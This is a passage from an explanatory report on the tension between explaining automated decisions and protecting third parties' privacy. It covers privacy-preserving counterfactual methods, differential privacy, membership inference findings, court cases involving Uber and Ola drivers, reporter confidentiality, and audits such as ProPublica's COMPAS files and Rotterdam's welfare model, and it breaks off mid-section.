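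In the lending example, the algorithm could widen Fiona's age from 24 to 24–27 to cover Gina, another accepted woman in Antwerp. The wider range also fits Ingrid, who is 26, but the lender's model refused her and would refuse anyone aged 26 or 27 with Fiona's other details. So Lisa could follow the explanation exactly and be turned down again.

Goethals and colleagues define "pureness" as the share of combinations that give the wanted result. It is 50% for Lisa's explanation and 42% for Rana's. They also measure lost detail by dividing the width of each range by the spread of that fact in the whole dataset. Fiona's new age range covers 3 of 47 years, or 6.4%. Her sex and city stay exact, so the average loss across the three facts is 2.1%.

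With k set at 10, Goethals compared CF-K with Mondrian, an algorithm that anonymises the whole dataset before anyone asks for an explanation:

| Dataset | Detail lost, CF-K | Detail lost, Mondrian | Pureness, CF-K | Pureness, Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6% | 16.0% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 3.8% | 7.1% | 93.2% | 69.2% |
| German credit | 21.4% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
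| Heart patients | 2.8% | 53.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital patients | 3.4% | 26.0% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
| Informs | 10.0% | 36.3% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

It clearly does less damage to widen only the record that someone will see. But the results for a ranking would probably be worse than these figures. Pureness was perfect for the heart patients because their age and sex hardly affected the model's predictions. In Rana's case, the marks that could identify the fifth candidate also decided the result, so widening them does more damage.

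Explanations got worse as k increased, and Goethals found that minority groups lost more detail because they are harder to anonymise. Protecting the people most at risk of being recognised therefore tends to reduce the quality of explanations the most.

### Using bands instead of exact values

Vo, Le and colleagues object in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* that CF-K takes a very large amount of computation because it queries the explanation program repeatedly. Whether this is a problem depends on the use. Goethals measured averages of 4 to 32 seconds per explanation on a laptop, so even at the slowest average, Rana's firm could answer all thirty-five rejected applicants in under 20 minutes.

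Vo and colleagues build the protection into the search instead. Their program divides each numerical fact into equal bands and learns which facts to change and which bands to move them to. It then reports the middle of each new band. They found that their method carried a lower risk of re-identification than the others they compared.

With five-mark bands, Rana's test mark of 70 falls in 70–74. The next band is 75–79, so the program would tell her that 77 would have won her a place. This is true, but it makes a gap of one mark look like a gap of seven. Rana would have much less reason to check her test paper for a single wrongly marked answer.

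Vo and colleagues think privacy would improve further if the decision system itself used bands. That would also make the explanation more accurate, because the bands would be part of the procedure applied to Rana. The firm would then have to treat marks of 70 and 74 as equal when it chose trainees, not only when it wrote to applicants.

### Inventing a successful applicant

The firm could also make up an applicant with marks of 75, 78 and 60, who would have scored 72.9 and won a place. If it checks that result against the real formula and cutoff, the statement is true and does not copy anyone's file. The firm should say that the applicant is imaginary, or Rana may think she has seen a rival's record.

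An imaginary applicant can show Rana how the formula works, but not how the firm treated the real applicants. She could not use the example to discover that someone had mistyped a mark or given a place to the manager's nephew.

Programs that generate realistic fictional people are usually trained on real people's data, which brings back some of the risk that Babaei and Wang measured. Goethals also warns that a program searching for plausible answers may produce a record that matches a real person's, and suggests that CF-K could widen such records too.

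### Limiting the influence of any one person

To use k-anonymity, a firm must guess which facts an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids this guess by limiting how much any one person's record can change what the firm releases. Suppose d and d′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the program that produces the release, and S is any set of possible results. The program satisfies ε-differential privacy if:

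Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The definition also limits membership inference:

| ε | Most that one record can multiply the chance of any result | Most members an attack can find while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 20% |
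| 10 | 22,000 times | Practically all |

A program meets the definition by adding randomness. One common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution. The average size of the noise is the most that one record could change the answer, divided by ε. If the firm publishes the average test mark, out of 100, of its two thousand former trainees, replacing one person's record can change that average by at most 100/2,000 = 0.05 marks. With ε = 1, the average size of the noise is also 0.05 marks, which is too small to notice.

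Once a result is private in this sense, anything calculated from it is private too, provided the calculation does not use the original records again.

### Adding noise to the model or to the explanation

In *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, Huang, Swoopes and colleagues compared two ways of adding noise. One method added it while training the model, so that every counterfactual calculated from it would be private. The other trained the model normally and added noise when someone asked for advice. In most tests, the attacks did roughly no better than guessing against either method.

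Adding noise during training on 5,000 records cut the model's accuracy on new HELOC applicants from 85% to 56% with ε = 1, and to 53% with ε = 0.5. Among 1,000 applicants, wrong predictions would rise from about 150 to about 435 with ε = 1. This is a large loss of accuracy, given that the attacks Pawelczyk and colleagues tried on HELOC had found only a few per cent of the training data.

Such an explanation can still be legally accurate if the lender uses the noisy model to make its decisions, because a counterfactual from that model then describes the procedure actually applied. But random noise may have caused the refusal, and the explanation would not reveal this to the applicant. If the lender used an accurate model for decisions and a noisy one for explanations, it would be describing a procedure it had not applied.

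Adding noise to the advice doesn't change the decisions. The program takes the model's estimate of a person's chance of success, adds Laplace noise, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and calculates how far the person is from acceptance. Suppose a lender accepts people with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and its model gives Lisa 40%. With ε = 1, the noise would raise her estimate above 50% about 45% of the time, and the program would calculate her advice as if the lender had accepted her. Even with ε = 10, this would happen about 18% of the time.

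Huang and colleagues noticed an unusual cluster of distances and attributed it to the cutoff. The distances became more accurate as the researchers raised ε to 5, 10 and 20, but budgets that large guarantee little privacy. With 1,000 or more features, the distances were inaccurate wherever the researchers added the noise.

Their proof for noisy advice also has a gap. The last step turns the noisy estimate into advice using the model's weights, which were learned from the training data without any added noise. The guarantee therefore covers the estimate but not the advice the applicant receives.

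### Why many explanations use up the guarantee

Each private answer still reveals a little, and people can combine answers. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) states the standard rule that if a program gives k pieces of advice, each with a privacy budget of ε, their combined budget is kε. If Rana's firm answered thirty-five rejected applicants with ε = 1 each, the total would be 35, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 1, the firm would have to add thirty-five times as much noise to each answer.

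Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, tried to make the privacy budget last longer. Their method explains a complicated model by fitting a simple formula to its behaviour around the asker's record. According to *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), the program adds noise during the fitting and uses its earlier private explanations to help produce new ones. Reusing those explanations uses no more of the budget because they are already private. This reduces the total budget used, but the total still grows whenever the program has to use the records again.

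Pentyala, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse*, avoid the problem by using the privacy budget only once. They train a private model, group similar records into clusters and publish a private centre for each cluster. To advise someone, their program links nearby centres and finds the shortest route from the person's position to a centre that the model accepts. This step doesn't use the original records, so training the model and building the clusters use the whole budget, however many people ask for advice.

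They compared this with routes through real records, records with added noise, and synthetic data designed to be private. The results for Adult, with five facts about each person, were:

| Points on the route | Average distance from real data | Facts changed per step | Unnecessary changes in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0 | 1.72 | 0.43 |
| Noisy records | 0.21 | 5.00 | 3.23 |
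| Private synthetic data | 0.15 | 2.36 | 1.27 |
| Private cluster centres | 0.01 | 3.79 | 1.45 |

Adding noise to individual records did worst, because the resulting advice required people to change everything at once. Cluster centres stayed closest to real data, but synthetic data produced simpler advice. On the HELOC dataset, the two methods were almost equally realistic.

Pentyala and colleagues trained private models that were right for 80.5% of people in Adult (ε = 1) and 70.5% in HELOC (ε = 3), so private models need not be close to guesswork on HELOC, as Huang and colleagues found theirs to be. Pentyala and colleagues used only five facts about each person, larger training sets and, for HELOC, a larger privacy budget. They did not test their cluster centres against attacks, which would be worthwhile because 500 centres for about 2,000 records means each centre represents only about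 four people.

Their example also shows that a good score for realism can mean little. The program advised a 41-year-old who worked 40 hours a week on how to get the model to predict a high income. When it used real records, the route ended at age 48 and 24 hours a week. When it used private centres, the route ended at age 52 and the same hours. Nobody could sensibly follow either route, and the private one took four years longer. Pentyala and colleagues accept that a human may need to correct such routes.

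### Explaining a private model with real records

Even a private model can come with explanations that are not private. Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried their membership inference attack on models trained with different amounts of noise. These are their results for the brain-signal data:

| Privacy budget | Model's accuracy | Attack's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack's accuracy with counterfactuals |
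|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

With ε = 3, counterfactuals raised the attack's success rate from 27% to 79%, as high as it had been on a model with no noise. That increase overstates their effect, because an attacker who is right only 27% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time. The noise may therefore have disrupted this particular attack more than it protected anyone's privacy.

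The leak most likely happened because of the choice of explanation program. Ezzeddine and colleagues used NICE, which draws on the original training records, but the noise protected only the model. A counterfactual calculated from the private model alone could not have broken the model's privacy guarantee.

The explanations hardly changed. In the brain-signal data, the average distance between a record and its counterfactual stayed between 5.78 and 6.22 across the privacy budgets, and the number of facts to change shifted only slightly. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that privacy need not make explanations worse, but call for studies of whether people still find them useful. Ferry and colleagues describe an earlier study of explanations for image models in which quality did fall as the budget tightened.

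A short explanation can also accompany a bad decision. With privacy protection set at ε = 3, the brain-signal model made about 130 mistakes per 1,000 records instead of 40. If it had been choosing borrowers, privacy protection would have harmed the people it wrongly refused, even though their explanations would have looked as good as before.

Training on fewer records can protect privacy without reducing accuracy. On the Wi-Fi data, Ezzeddine and colleagues chose the most informative 10% of the available records and trained a model without noise that was as accurate as one trained on all of them. That model could not leak the other 90%, but NICE still could unless it ignored them too.

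### Blurring feature attributions

Ben Hmida and colleagues developed defences for feature attributions that do not require retraining the model. Some explanation methods have settings that a program can adjust so that the explanations leak less. For methods without such settings, the program limits extreme attribution values, sets very small ones to zero and adds noise.

Applied to Rana's attributions relative to the fifth candidate, the blurring might work like this:

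| Step | Test | Experience | Reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Limit values to between −1.5 and +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Set values smaller than 0.5 to zero | −1.5 | +1.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Add noise | −1.2 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Rana can no longer calculate the fifth candidate's test mark, but the final figures suggest that she finished ahead of that candidate, so she might complain about a correct ranking. If the ranking were wrong, the firm could dismiss a positive total as noise.

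Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the defences cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% on three image datasets, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. For LIME explanations on the road-sign dataset, the share of training images that their attack found fell from 21.5% to 0.1%. Training the model with noise instead reduced the share only to 18.5%. This small drop is not very surprising, because the privacy budget for that dataset was 9, and a larger budget means weaker protection.

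Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, after finding that a measure of accuracy gave inconsistent results. Their figure can mislead, because a program that gave every applicant three zeros would score perfectly for stability and explain nothing. They also selected the settings that worked best against their own attack, and acknowledge that the defences offer no formal guarantee.

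### Hiding the asker during the search

Private retrieval lets an applicant find the nearest accepted record without revealing their own record to the institution. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* mentions an earlier method that limits what both sides learn but finds only an approximate match.

This would do little for Rana, whose marks the firm already has. It could help someone who wants to know whether an application would succeed before handing over any data. But a search that returns a real person's record still exposes that person, even if the institution never learns who searched.

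*Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (2024) extends the approach to facts the applicant cannot change, such as a place of birth. If the search returns only people who share those facts with the applicant, its answers will be more relevant but may also be easier to link to a name.

### Why rankings are hard to protect with noise

Differential privacy suits explanations that depend on thousands of people, but Rana's result depends on one person, the fifth candidate. If that candidate had scored 65, Rana would have won a place. Suppose the firm wants its letters to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1, and it is certain to tell Rana that she lost by one test point. It would then have to tell her the same thing at least 37% of the time if the fifth candidate had scored 65, even though she would have won.

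The decision has the same problem as the letter, because in any strict ranking a single record can determine who gets the last place. The firm could satisfy the definition only by choosing its trainees partly at random.

Averages of small groups are no easier to protect. One person's record can change the average test mark of five winners by up to 20 marks, so with ε = 1 the noise would also average 20 marks. Rana lost her place because of a two-mark typing error, and anyone looking for an error that small has to see the fifth candidate's real marks and the documents behind them.

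## When disclosure puts identifiable people at risk

If Rana sees the fifth candidate's real marks, the candidate may suffer only embarrassment over a former employer's lukewarm opinion. A passenger who reports a taxi driver for making threats has more to fear, because the driver may know where the passenger lives. The case for secrecy depends partly on who would be exposed, and the evidence for embarrassment, retaliation and physical danger comes from very different sources.

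### Teachers ranked by name in newspapers

The best-known examples of public embarrassment involve teachers. In August 2010 the Los Angeles Times published ratings of about 6,000 named primary school teachers. An economist had calculated the ratings with a value-added method broadly like the one in the Houston teachers' case. The newspaper divided the teachers into five equal groups, from "least effective" to "most effective", so a fifth of them had to be rated "least effective" however well everyone taught.

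A teacher the paper had rated "less effective" died by suicide the following month. People close to him told reporters that the rating had upset him, and the teachers' union urged the paper to take the ratings down. Nobody established that publishing the rating caused his death.

Many of the ratings also depended on the choice of formula. In 2011 Briggs and Domingue, two researchers at the University of Colorado, recalculated the ratings with a model that included more facts about pupils and schools. More than half of the teachers got a different rating for reading, and about four in ten did for maths.

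New York City released ratings of about 18,000 named teachers in February 2012, after their union lost a lawsuit to prevent the release. City officials put the average margin of error at 35 percentile points for maths and 53 for English. The New York Post still singled out one woman as the city's worst teacher. The union said that reporters came to her home, and that her score was low because she taught small classes of children who were still learning English.

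Later that year New York State changed its law so that parents could learn the ratings of their own children's current teachers, but the public would get figures without names. In 2014 a California appeals court let the Los Angeles school district withhold teachers' names from a later set of scores.

These teachers were exposed to readers across a city, while only Rana would read a letter to her unless she passed it on. The Swiss court in Ticino gave little weight to embarrassment in front of rivals. That seems right when a degree or test mark is disclosed, but less so when a bad reference is.

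### Evidence of retaliation and violence

A reader can retaliate only if they blame someone and have some power over that person. eBay used to let buyers and sellers rate each other openly. In 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings because buyers were withholding honest criticism for fear of getting a bad rating in return.

Employers have more power than online sellers. In the 2020 financial year, 55.8% of the charges filed with the EEOC, the US agency that investigated Rosalie Tung's complaint, alleged retaliation. These were allegations rather than findings, and many of the people who made them had complained to their employer openly. The figure therefore shows that complainants often report reprisals, but it doesn't measure how often an explanation reveals who complained.

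The evidence on physical danger consists mainly of individual cases. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a man had bought a woman's workplace address from an online information service, gone there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that such a business must take reasonable care before it sells someone's details, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

The service in that case sold an address rather than explaining a decision, but an explanation can contain the same kind of fact. A stalker could use the name of the firm where the fifth candidate is about to start work, but would have no use for a reference mark of 58.

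### What the Uber and Ola drivers asked for

A ride-hailing company's file on a driver can contain criticism from passengers whom the driver has met alone and taken home. Drivers for two such companies, Uber and Ola, asked to see their files in three lawsuits that the Amsterdam District Court decided in March 2021. The drivers, who were from the UK and Portugal, sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled driver data from the Netherlands, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported them.

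Uber had shown drivers only their average rating over the last 500 trips. The court ordered it to give them the ratings for each trip, and ordered Ola to release its ratings too. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that both companies had to anonymize passengers' feedback or ratings to protect their privacy. Two drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud won access to the data behind the accusation. The court refused most of the other requests, finding that the drivers had not been specific enough and that disclosure had to be balanced against passengers' privacy.

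*The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers*, on the UK Human Rights Blog, explains that Ola also had to disclose the data it used for a "fraud probability score" and for an earnings profile that influenced who got work. One driver had lost pay because a program declared some of his trips invalid. The court found that no human had intervened before the deductions.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the drivers most of what they wanted. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and the weight of each "at an aggregated level". The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies had invoked trade secrets, but the judges considered it disproportionate to withhold everything when a partial explanation would protect those secrets.

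In the separate case about deactivated accounts, Uber had to give drivers the personal data it had based its decisions on, so that they could check that the data was accurate and lawfully used, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber and Ola had also argued that disclosing fraud allegations would undermine their platforms' security, but the court rejected this, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, whose title misdescribes the case.

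Uber did not immediately provide the information after losing the case. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Removing the passenger's name or the trip

An anonymous rating hides a passenger's identity only if the driver cannot connect it to a trip. Suppose a driver called Theo makes nine trips in a day and later receives the nine ratings in trip order, without names. Eight are five stars and the fourth is one star. Theo remembers arguing with his fourth passenger about a child seat, and he remembers the front door where the argument ended. He can go back there even if he never knew the passenger's surname.

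The court let Uber blur the places where trips began and ended. This helps protect the passenger if the file reaches someone else, but Theo may still remember where he drove, so it may not protect the passenger from him. According to the ADCU statement, drivers may also be unable to check their fares or compare their earnings without exact locations.

Uber could instead list the ratings in random order, without the trips they came from. Theo could then check that his average was calculated correctly, but he could not point out that the passenger who gave him one star had wanted him to carry a child illegally.

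Even an average can give someone away if the driver watches it closely. Suppose Theo's average over 500 trips is exactly 4.900 and the app shows two decimal places. A new one-star rating replaces an old five-star one, so the average falls by:

4/500 = 0.008

The new average is 4.892, and the app now shows 4.89 instead of 4.90. If the number changes just after a passenger gets out, Theo can guess why. The company could prevent this by updating averages once a week, with little downside for drivers.

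It is harder to hide who made an accusation than who gave a rating, because the accused person needs details to respond. If Uber suspends Theo for taking an unnecessary detour to raise a fare, he needs to know which trip it means so that he can explain that the police had closed a bridge. If Uber mentions only "a trip in May", all he can do is deny the accusation.

| What the company gives Theo | Could he recognise the passenger? | What could he contest? |
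|---|---|---|
| A weekly average | Probably not | Very little |
| Ratings in random order | Only if he made few trips | The calculation of the average |
| Ratings listed by trip | Yes, if he remembers the trip | The calculation and any unfair rating |
| An accusation without the trip | Perhaps, from the details | Very little |
| An accusation with the trip | Probably | The facts |

The conflict is smaller when the company has evidence of its own. For a detour, it could show Theo a map of the route and the fare. He would know who the passenger was, but not whether the passenger had complained. This doesn't work for a threat made inside the car, where the passenger's account may be the only evidence. Theo can't answer that accusation properly without details that identify the passenger, so closed review may be the safest option, provided the reviewer also hears his side.

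### The fine on Uber

Theo's ratings matter more if a program can close his account because of them. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions of this kind, after complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL's statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

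Uber disputes part of this and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and called the fine disproportionate. Uber said it deactivated the accounts of 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board lists the legal basis as Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. This part of the case is therefore formally about general information rather than the reasons for each deactivation. But according to an MLex report cited in Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, the authority also thought the reasons Uber gave were not detailed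 enough for drivers to understand or challenge the decisions.

None of these accounts lists passengers' identities among the missing information. Uber could have fixed much of the problem without exposing anyone. For example, a company could tell drivers that it reviews any account whose average rating stays below 4.6 for 100 trips, and that a named department makes the final decision. Theo could then check whether the company had followed its own procedure. He would need individual ratings only if he thought some were false or unfair.

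A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, goes further for platform workers. Kaamel explains that it requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close an account, and that member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. The platform must give reasons and, in principle, answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. A human decision-maker can read a complaint in full and ask the passenger questions, so there is less need to show the complaint to the driver. But the driver then depends on the decision-maker's diligence.

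### Protecting people who report others

The EU's Digital Services Act has a more precise rule for people who report online content. Under Article 17, a hosting service, such as a social network, must give reasons when it removes a user's post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, whether it acted on a notice and whether it used automated means. It identifies the person who sent the notice only "where strictly necessary".

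The Act's recitals give infringement of intellectual property as an example. If someone says that a video copies their film, the user who posted it needs to know who claims to own the film to dispute the claim. If someone reports a post for inciting violence, the user can dispute that without knowing who reported it. A name is therefore necessary when it is part of the accusation. For notices about child sexual abuse, Article 16 does not require the sender to give a name.

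Leaving out a reporter's name protects them less when they report content about themselves. For example, a man who posts private photographs of a former partner will probably guess who complained.

Child protection agencies faced this problem long before automated scoring. In *D v NSPCC* (1977), a mother wanted to know who had told a British children's charity that her baby was being ill-treated. The report was false, and she said the visit from the charity's inspector had made her ill. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed the charity to keep the informant's identity secret. The judges reasoned that people would stop reporting abuse if the charity could not promise confidentiality.

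That reasoning is about protecting future reporters and the children they might help, so it applies even when the person asking would not harm the informant and the accusation was wrong. As a result, the mother could not sue whoever had made the false report.

Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate reports about children. A program calculates the score, from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. State law generally prohibits officials from releasing data that would identify the person who made a report. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers could not see the scores.

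Protecting the reporter does not require keeping the whole score secret. The county could tell a mother that her past use of drug treatment services had raised the score, and she could say if the record belonged to someone else. Listing "a report by school staff on 3 March" would be riskier, because she may know which teacher spoke to her child that day. The county therefore needs to check what each reason would reveal to the particular parent.

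### Laws that treat danger as a reason to refuse

The GDPR protects "the rights and freedoms of others" without ranking the harms that a disclosure might cause. Some other laws refer to danger directly:

| Law | When an organisation may withhold personal data | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, Article 35 | Access might harm another person's life or body, or unfairly infringe their property or other interests | Tell the person who asked why it is refusing |
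| Canada's PIPEDA, a federal privacy law for businesses, section 9 | Access could reasonably be expected to threaten another person's life or security | Release the rest of the record if it can separate the dangerous part |
| The UK's Data Protection Act 2018, Schedule 3 | Access to certain health, social work or education data would be likely to seriously harm anyone's physical or mental health | Release whatever does not carry that risk |

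These grounds based on physical danger or serious harm to health would not normally cover the fifth candidate's marks. South Korea's law could still protect the marks as one of the candidate's "other interests". Article 37-2 of that law separately gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, which an organisation can refuse only for a justifiable reason.

Canada and the UK protect third parties even when disclosure wouldn't endanger them. In Canada, a business must generally remove other people's information before giving someone access to their own. In the UK, it may withhold information that identifies another person unless that person consents or disclosure is reasonable without consent. To decide whether someone is identifiable, UK organisations must consider other information that the person asking probably has or could obtain. This test suits Theo's case well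 because it includes what he remembers about the trip.

Secrecy can also be dangerous, and Canada's law makes an exception for this. Its rule against revealing third parties' information does not apply if the requester needs the information because someone's life, health or security is under threat. James Farrar, who helped lead the Amsterdam cases, recounts in WageIndicator's *Gig Economy Data* that he was attacked in his taxi and that Uber would not name the passenger, even to the police. His experience shows that the person whose identity is withheld can be more dangerous than the person asking for it. The Canadian exception might not have helped him once the attack was over, though, since it refers to a present threat.

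All these laws require an organisation to predict what someone will do with the information, often with little evidence. Rana's firm wouldn't know whether a rejected applicant was the violent former partner of a successful one. Before disclosing the successful applicants' records, it could ask them whether they had reason to object. This would reveal some dangers the firm could not see, although some applicants might object just to avoid scrutiny.

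Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025) quotes the EU Court of Justice's view that controllers should choose, "wherever possible", a way of providing personal data that does not infringe other people's rights. This might mean giving Theo a route map without the complaint, or confirming the total score to the fifth candidate without revealing the reference.

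### Why nobody knows how often explanations cause harm

No regulator or researcher appears to have counted how many people have faced embarrassment, retaliation or danger because of explanations of automated decisions. The closest evidence comes from newspapers, online marketplaces, workplaces and data brokers. Courts have therefore had to weigh a documented need for information against a risk they can only estimate.

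The lack of reported cases does not show that explanations are safe. If a driver confronts a passenger about a rating, the passenger may never learn that the company released it. Organisations in the EU must report many data breaches to regulators, but a lawful answer to an access request is not a breach, so it does not appear in breach statistics. Courts and companies also hide names in the cases that look most dangerous. If no passenger was harmed after the Amsterdam rulings, that could be because the drivers were never a threat or because anonymity worked.

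Harm to people who are told too little is easier to document, because they know they have lost work and can sue. A rival whose file someone else has read usually doesn't know it. Rana's firm could partly correct this imbalance by telling the fifth candidate whenever it discloses the record and giving them someone to contact if problems follow.

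## Whether audits can replace individual disclosure without exposing people

If Rana's firm never showed Rana the record, it would have nothing to tell the fifth candidate. An auditor could instead study several years of the firm's decisions and publish only the overall results. Suppose the auditor finds that, among 800 past applicants, women got four marks fewer for experience than men with the same careers. Rana could not learn this even from the fifth candidate's file, because two people's marks can differ for many reasons.

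But the auditor has to collect those 800 files, and most of the people in them will never hear about the audit.

### The defendants in ProPublica's files

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people, a disparity no defendant could have worked out from their own score.

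Anyone can download the records behind ProPublica's "Machine Bias" story. *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* includes defendants' criminal histories, time in jail and prison, demographic details and risk scores. According to the teaching case study *Predicting Crime*, one file has 53 columns and 7,214 rows, one for each defendant. The file includes each person's first name, last name and date of birth, so readers can identify defendants without linking the file to other data.

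ProPublica needed the names to match scores from the sheriff's office with court records, but readers who only want to check the statistics don't need them. Much of the information was already public under Florida law, but looking up one person's court record takes more effort than searching a spreadsheet of thousands of people. If a court later seals one of these records, it cannot retrieve the copies people have already made.

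Publishing individual records helped people check ProPublica's audit. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied a two-year limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so one file contained over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. Barenstein found the mistake by looking at dates, so he could also have found it in a version with codes instead of names.

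### The rows behind Rotterdam's graphs

The Dutch city of Rotterdam tried to give journalists an audit file without exposing anyone. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model to rank welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, and it investigated about a thousand of the highest-ranked people a year on average. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code for an investigation published in 2023.

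Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It instead sent histograms, graphs showing how many people fall into each range of values. But the graphs came in a web page, and the page's source code contained real people's rows of data. The city confirmed the mistake, said it "should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer.

The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but the model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and the number of days at their current address. If someone moved in on 1 March 2015 and the city counted the days on 1 January 2017, their row would contain the number 672. A neighbour who remembered the moving date could search for that number, check the age and gender, and then read how caseworkers had assessed the person, perhaps including comments on their appearance.

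The journalists moved the data to a secure location, restricted access and decided to delete it after publication. They used it to score each person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with everything else unchanged. This let them test whether gender itself affected the score, which comparing the average scores of men and women could not show. They found that the model gave higher risk scores to women, parents, young people and people who struggled with Dutch, among others.

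Privacy also limited what the journalists could find out. The city would not tell them whether people with high scores had committed fraud, so they couldn't determine whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. They ran all their tests on both the leaked rows and artificial records designed to resemble the real ones. Rotterdam could have produced and released artificial records itself, but it would first have had to check that none closely matched a real person.

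### A survey with more boxes than students

The US government has asked universities for counts and averages instead of individual files, but some of the groups they must report on may contain only one student. In December 2025 the Department of Education opened a survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), to find out whether universities still considered race in admissions after the Supreme Court barred affirmative action in 2023. The survey covers applicants, admitted students and enrolled students for the current year and the six before it. Universities must break the figures down by race and sex, and then by characteristics such as test scores, grades and family income.

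Suppose a small college enrols 60 new students and sorts them by two sexes, seven racial categories and five bands of test scores. That makes 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 possible groups, more than there are students. The survey also collects the average grant for such groups. If a group has only one student, the average is that student's grant.

Seventeen states raised this objection when they sued in March 2026. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) warns that some boxes might contain a single student, too few for any statistical conclusion and enough to reveal personal details. In a brief supporting the states, the Association of American Universities (2026) and ten other associations quoted the department's replies to earlier complaints. The department had said that small groups are common in its surveys and that it would decide how to protect the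 data after collecting it but before publishing any.

A statistical agency can reasonably collect detailed figures and publish coarser ones, since it may need the detail for its analysis. But the department acknowledged that it had not promised to keep the data confidential, so universities had to send in the figures before they knew who might see them.

The courts have not resolved the objection. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Saylor, 2026) found that the department probably had the authority to collect the data but had probably acted unlawfully by rushing to meet an unexplained 120-day deadline. The judge temporarily stopped the department from enforcing the survey against the states' public universities, but put off the privacy question. Three weeks later, *Memorandum and Order on Motion of Intervenors for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (Saylor,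 2026) extended this protection to about 178 more institutions. Universities outside the case still had to respond. By July the department had asked the court to let it supply a better explanation while the survey stayed in force, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts and Other States Sued the U.S. Department of Education* (2026).

The survey may also miss the people who are most important to cover. *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (Alonso, 2026) reports that only 17% of the institutions that answered a questionnaire had all seven years of undergraduate data. Some institutions had not kept records of applicants who never enrolled, including everyone they rejected.

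The government has also tried to obtain individual applicants' records from Harvard. A federal judge dismissed its lawsuit on 2 November 2026 but allowed it to try again (Quinn, 2026, *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed*). The government had not taken the steps required before suing (Rahman, 2026, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*). The judge did not decide whether the government could lawfully demand such records.

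Individual records can matter a lot in an admissions audit. In the lawsuit that led to the 2023 ruling, experts for each side analysed confidential data on Harvard's applicants and disagreed about whether the university discriminated against Asian Americans, partly because they differed on whether to include the "personal rating" that Harvard's staff gave each applicant. Nobody could settle that argument with a table of race, sex, grades and test scores, because such a table would not contain the rating.

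### Subtracting one table from another

Subtracting totals, which could reveal the fifth candidate's score, also works on published audit tables. Suppose Rana's firm publishes these figures to show how it treats disabled applicants:

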